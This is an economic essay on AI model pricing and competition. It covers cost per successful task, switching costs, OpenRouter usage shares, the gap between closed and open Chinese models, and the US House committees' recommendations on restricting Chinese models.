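A model that costs a tenth as much can still be more expensive overall if an employee has to check its work. This helps explain why the evidence on switching is mixed. On one large marketplace for AI models, the leading American developers' share of use fell from 62% to 23% in the first half of 2026. Yet within about a year, the number of companies paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900.

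### The price of a finished job

Customers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. A model that succeeds 60% of the time needs 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7 attempts per success on average, and someone has to check each attempt:

cost per success = (price of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one attempt | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
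| Cost per success if checking costs $2 | $3.50 | $3.33 |
| Cost per success if checking costs $0.10 | $0.33 | $1.22 |

The two models cost the same when checking costs $1.70, or about two minutes of an employee's time at $50 an hour. The cheap model therefore suits work that software can check, such as code with automatic tests, even if the work is important.

Rolfes (2026), a PitchBook analyst, applied similar arithmetic to July 2026 prices in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*. One attempt at a typical agent's task cost $0.60 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $0.13 with Meta's Muse Spark. Rolfes assumed that each failure cost $17 in staff time and that the models succeeded 90% and 75% of the time, respectively. A finished task then cost $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark. The result depends on the assumed success rates, and Muse Spark would have matched Opus's cost at a rate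 of 87.6%. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Rolfes points out that a model that misreads a task once will often misread it again, so the formula makes cheap models look better than they are.

Rolfes concluded that the market was splitting into a premium tier and a cheap one. Rolfes wrote that a cut of 15% or more in OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagship price before the end of August would prove this wrong. In August, OpenAI temporarily cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by more than that, but the two tiers did not merge, because Luna's price had fallen even further.

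Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared the cost of running a standard set of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it generated about twice as many tokens as a typical model. The tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with Sol, a saving of only 29%, and Kimi K3 ran at less than half Sol's speed.

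### What customers choose

Much of the research on which AI models customers actually choose uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes.

Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked OpenRouter traffic from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models did not visibly change. Google's fast, cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash became popular without obviously reducing use of similar models. Customers evidently switched more readily between versions of one developer's model than between developers. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a later workshop, reports the same pattern. However, OpenRouter's daily traffic grew about fivefold during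 Fradkin's study period, which could have hidden losses to a competitor.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the study to December 2025 and found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. In a successor paper with the same title, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the discount at about 90%. Yet open models' share of tokens rose only from 25% to 45% between January and August 2025, then fell back to 25%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the reversal to closed models from xAI, especially the cheap Grok Code Fast 1. Many customers apparently wanted a low price and did not care whether the weights were open.

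*State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison understates how strongly customers respond to price, because the more expensive models are usually better.

Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. A host that cut its price by 10% processed about 11% more tokens. Some of these tokens came from other hosts, so a general price cut would raise total use by less and probably reduce the industry's revenue at first. The estimate also includes choices made by OpenRouter's software, which selects a host partly by price when customers do not pick one. Over longer periods, companies can find new uses for cheap AI. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew more than a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026, according to Taboga.

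Model choice also varies with the kind of work. In late 2025, programmers on OpenRouter used the highest-scoring models on average, and translators the lowest-scoring. Customers doing search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while those doing translation paid $0.17 and those doing legal work $0.16. The legal figure is surprising, since legal mistakes can be expensive. Perhaps much of this work was sorting long documents that a lawyer would read anyway.

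Fradkin found that popular coding apps used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek side by side. This could mean that individual users multi-home, like drivers who work for both Uber and Lyft, or that each user has a favourite and the favourites differ. Demirer and colleagues therefore also examined individual companies' use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. By mid-2025 almost half of these companies used more than one model in a given month, up from about a quarter two years earlier. Most of those using several models still did over 90% of their work with one, so they were probably only experimenting with the others. However, Azure did not yet offer Claude, so a company that used GPT there and Claude elsewhere could appear to use only one model.

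Even if each customer changes slowly, the market has become less concentrated. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal companies. Du reports that this index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly the change from two equal companies to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, using a threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. American competition authorities lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, and by their standard the market was still highly concentrated.

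### How much use has moved to Chinese models?

Reports of a Chinese takeover in AI rely heavily on OpenRouter data. TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper* cites a Juniper Research study of OpenRouter traffic, and ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) uses OpenRouter's list of popular models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarizes a congressional report, gives a download figure instead.

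| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taboga | Tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models from four leading American developers fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July |
| TechRadar | Work on OpenRouter | American developers fell from about 70% in 2025 to about 30% |
| ABC News | Most popular models on OpenRouter | All of the top five were Chinese in the month to late July 2026 |
| Bot Mutiny | Downloads from the leading collection of open models | Chinese models had 41% over a year |
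| Tully | Companies paying Anthropic over $100,000 a year | Rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 |

The first three rows describe the same marketplace, so they are not independent evidence. OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models and switch between them easily, and Demirer and colleagues describe its customers as disproportionately young companies. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy Claude through Amazon. OpenRouter is also small compared with Azure, which processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, more than four times OpenRouter's rate that April.

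The remaining 77% in Taboga's figures includes open models from American companies as well as Chinese models. The American developers' closed models processed 4.6 trillion tokens a week in January 2026 and 13.2 trillion in July, but use of other models grew much faster.

A share of tokens can also be very different from a share of spending. Taboga cites average prices from 2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still held, and open models handled all of the remaining traffic, then for every 100 million tokens:

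- The four American developers would take 23 × $1.86 = $42.78.
- Everyone else would take 77 × $0.23 = $17.71.

With 23% of the tokens, the American developers would have 71% of the spending.

Spending figures can also understate the use of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. They ran free copies of the models on computers they paid for separately.

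The number of Anthropic customers spending more than $100,000 grew to 11,900 despite cheap alternatives. This figure covers only Anthropic, and some customers may have passed $100,000 by using more of a service they already had. It also does not show how much work these companies gave to cheaper models at the same time.

### What holds customers and what frees them

Several things make it harder to leave an AI supplier:

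- **Tools:** A coding agent such as Claude Code needs permission to read a company's files and connections to its other software. Staff have to set these up again for a different agent.
- **Stored context:** A chatbot's record of earlier conversations does not transfer easily to a competitor.
- **Security reviews:** Banks and hospitals need a supplier that accepts legal responsibility for their data. A downloaded model comes with no such contract.
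- **Bundling:** A company that already rents computers from Google or Microsoft can buy AI from the same supplier, along with support and a guarantee of reliable service.
- **Capacity:** Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computing power.

A chatbot's memory is a switching cost, not a network effect. Evans argues in *How will OpenAI compete?* that it may keep one person from leaving but does not make the service better for anyone else. Most people may have little stored context to lose, since 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Evans thinks spending heavily to gain users arguably worked for Uber because Uber had a network effect, and doubts that OpenAI has one.

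For a business, the cost of switching is largely fixed, while the saving grows with use. Suppose switching takes $300,000 of staff time and cuts the AI bill by 80%. A company that spends $1 million a month on AI recovers the cost in less than two weeks, but one that spends $10,000 a month needs more than three years. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The difficulty of switching also varies within a company. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

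Common interfaces reduce switching costs. A developer who uses models through OpenRouter can try another one without signing a new contract or learning a new set of commands. Evans suggests that when two suppliers use different standards, AI can write the extra code needed to support both.

Automatic routing goes further by choosing a model for each request. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) argues that most requests are easy enough for a cheap model, so a company can keep the expensive one for the rest. If the expensive model costs $1 a request, the cheap one costs 10 cents and 80% of requests are easy, the average cost is:

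0.20 × $1.00 + 0.80 × $0.10 = $0.28

The company saves 72% without giving up the better model. The better model's supplier keeps the customer but loses 80% of the revenue from it, unless the supplier also sells the cheap model. The real saving will be smaller if the router sends hard requests to the cheap model and someone has to correct the results.

The company that owns the app employees use can decide which AI model handles their requests. Rolfes therefore expects OpenAI and Anthropic to compete for control of that app. But other companies make such apps too. Anysphere, for example, built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

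### Restrictions on Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) used Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash as examples in a report published on 20 November. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to answer about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and to summarise 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 families of Chinese models. In the findings that Bot Mutiny summarised, the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

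The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect Chinese AI to follow the same course and become expensive once companies depend on it. They note that new licences already require some large businesses to negotiate separate terms. In effect, they are comparing the Chinese developers to Uber. Their warning is more convincing for future models, because the developers cannot take back those that American companies have already downloaded.

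The committees made 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, recording where models come from, and supporting American open-weight models. In a ranking the committees reviewed, the highest-ranked American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, so companies subject to a ban might have to accept a worse model or pay more.

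The recommendations are not law. Taboga reports that a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies had not passed by August 2026. Australia and the Czech Republic banned DeepSeek's products from government systems in 2025.

The security arguments support some restrictions better than others. Running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, as the committees acknowledge, but it does not remove faults in the model itself. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. The committees also warn that someone removed most of the safeguards from a Zhipu model for an estimated $4,400, but barring American contractors from using that model would not stop a criminal from downloading it.

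A ban would keep out cheap suppliers, as taxi licensing did, and American AI companies could then charge the affected customers more. But unlike New York's taxi owners, they could still cut prices and expand. New American developers could also enter the market, so the ban would not create the fixed supply that once made a taxi medallion worth $1 million.

Both kinds of rule apply to categories that a company may be able to avoid. Uber grew in New York because the law treated its cars as black cars. A government that banned Chinese models would have to decide whether Composer 2, an American product built on a Chinese model, counts as Chinese.

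### How far behind are open models?

In February 2026, Evans put Chinese developers six months behind the leaders. The House committees reject six months as a safe assumption in areas such as cybersecurity. They cite a Zhipu model that, in September 2026, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview from five months earlier, a gap only slightly shorter than Evans's estimate. The best single estimate for late 2026 is about five months, measured against models the leaders had announced. The leaders may have had better models in development.

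The gap looks smaller on some tests. In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index, about level with Claude Opus 4.8. Eight days later, Anthropic released Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3.

Such tests may overstate the ability of a model that learned partly by copying a better one's answers. Taboga explains that such a model can reproduce the right steps without learning how to recover from a wrong one. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over ten steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% over a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Chinese developers also train their models in other ways, so this is only a reason why the gap may be larger on long tasks.

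A lasting quality gap between models can support two prices because customers value the same improvement differently. Suppose the leading model succeeds at 95% of jobs and an open one at 90%. If each failure costs a bank $50, the leading model saves it $2.50 a job (0.05 × $50). If each failure costs a shop 10 cents, the leading model saves it half a cent. If the leading model costs $1 more per job, the bank will pay for it and the shop will not. Each customer can keep making its own choice for years, even as both models improve.

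The premium for any job shrinks as both models near 100% accuracy. If they reach 99.5% and 99%, the better one saves the bank only 25 cents a job, and the bank will switch too. Christensen called this overshooting, and some customers think it has already happened. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive who uses DeepSeek to look for business leads, told the Associated Press that over 90% of people do not need Anthropic's best models. Demirer and colleagues found in December 2025 that at least 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models well below the top score.

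To keep charging more, the leading AI companies have to make models that can do jobs that older models cannot. They also have to recover the cost of each lead before rivals catch up. If a company spends an extra $5 billion to stay five months ahead, its premium has to bring in $1 billion a month above its other costs, or $2 billion a month if the lead shrinks to two and a half months.
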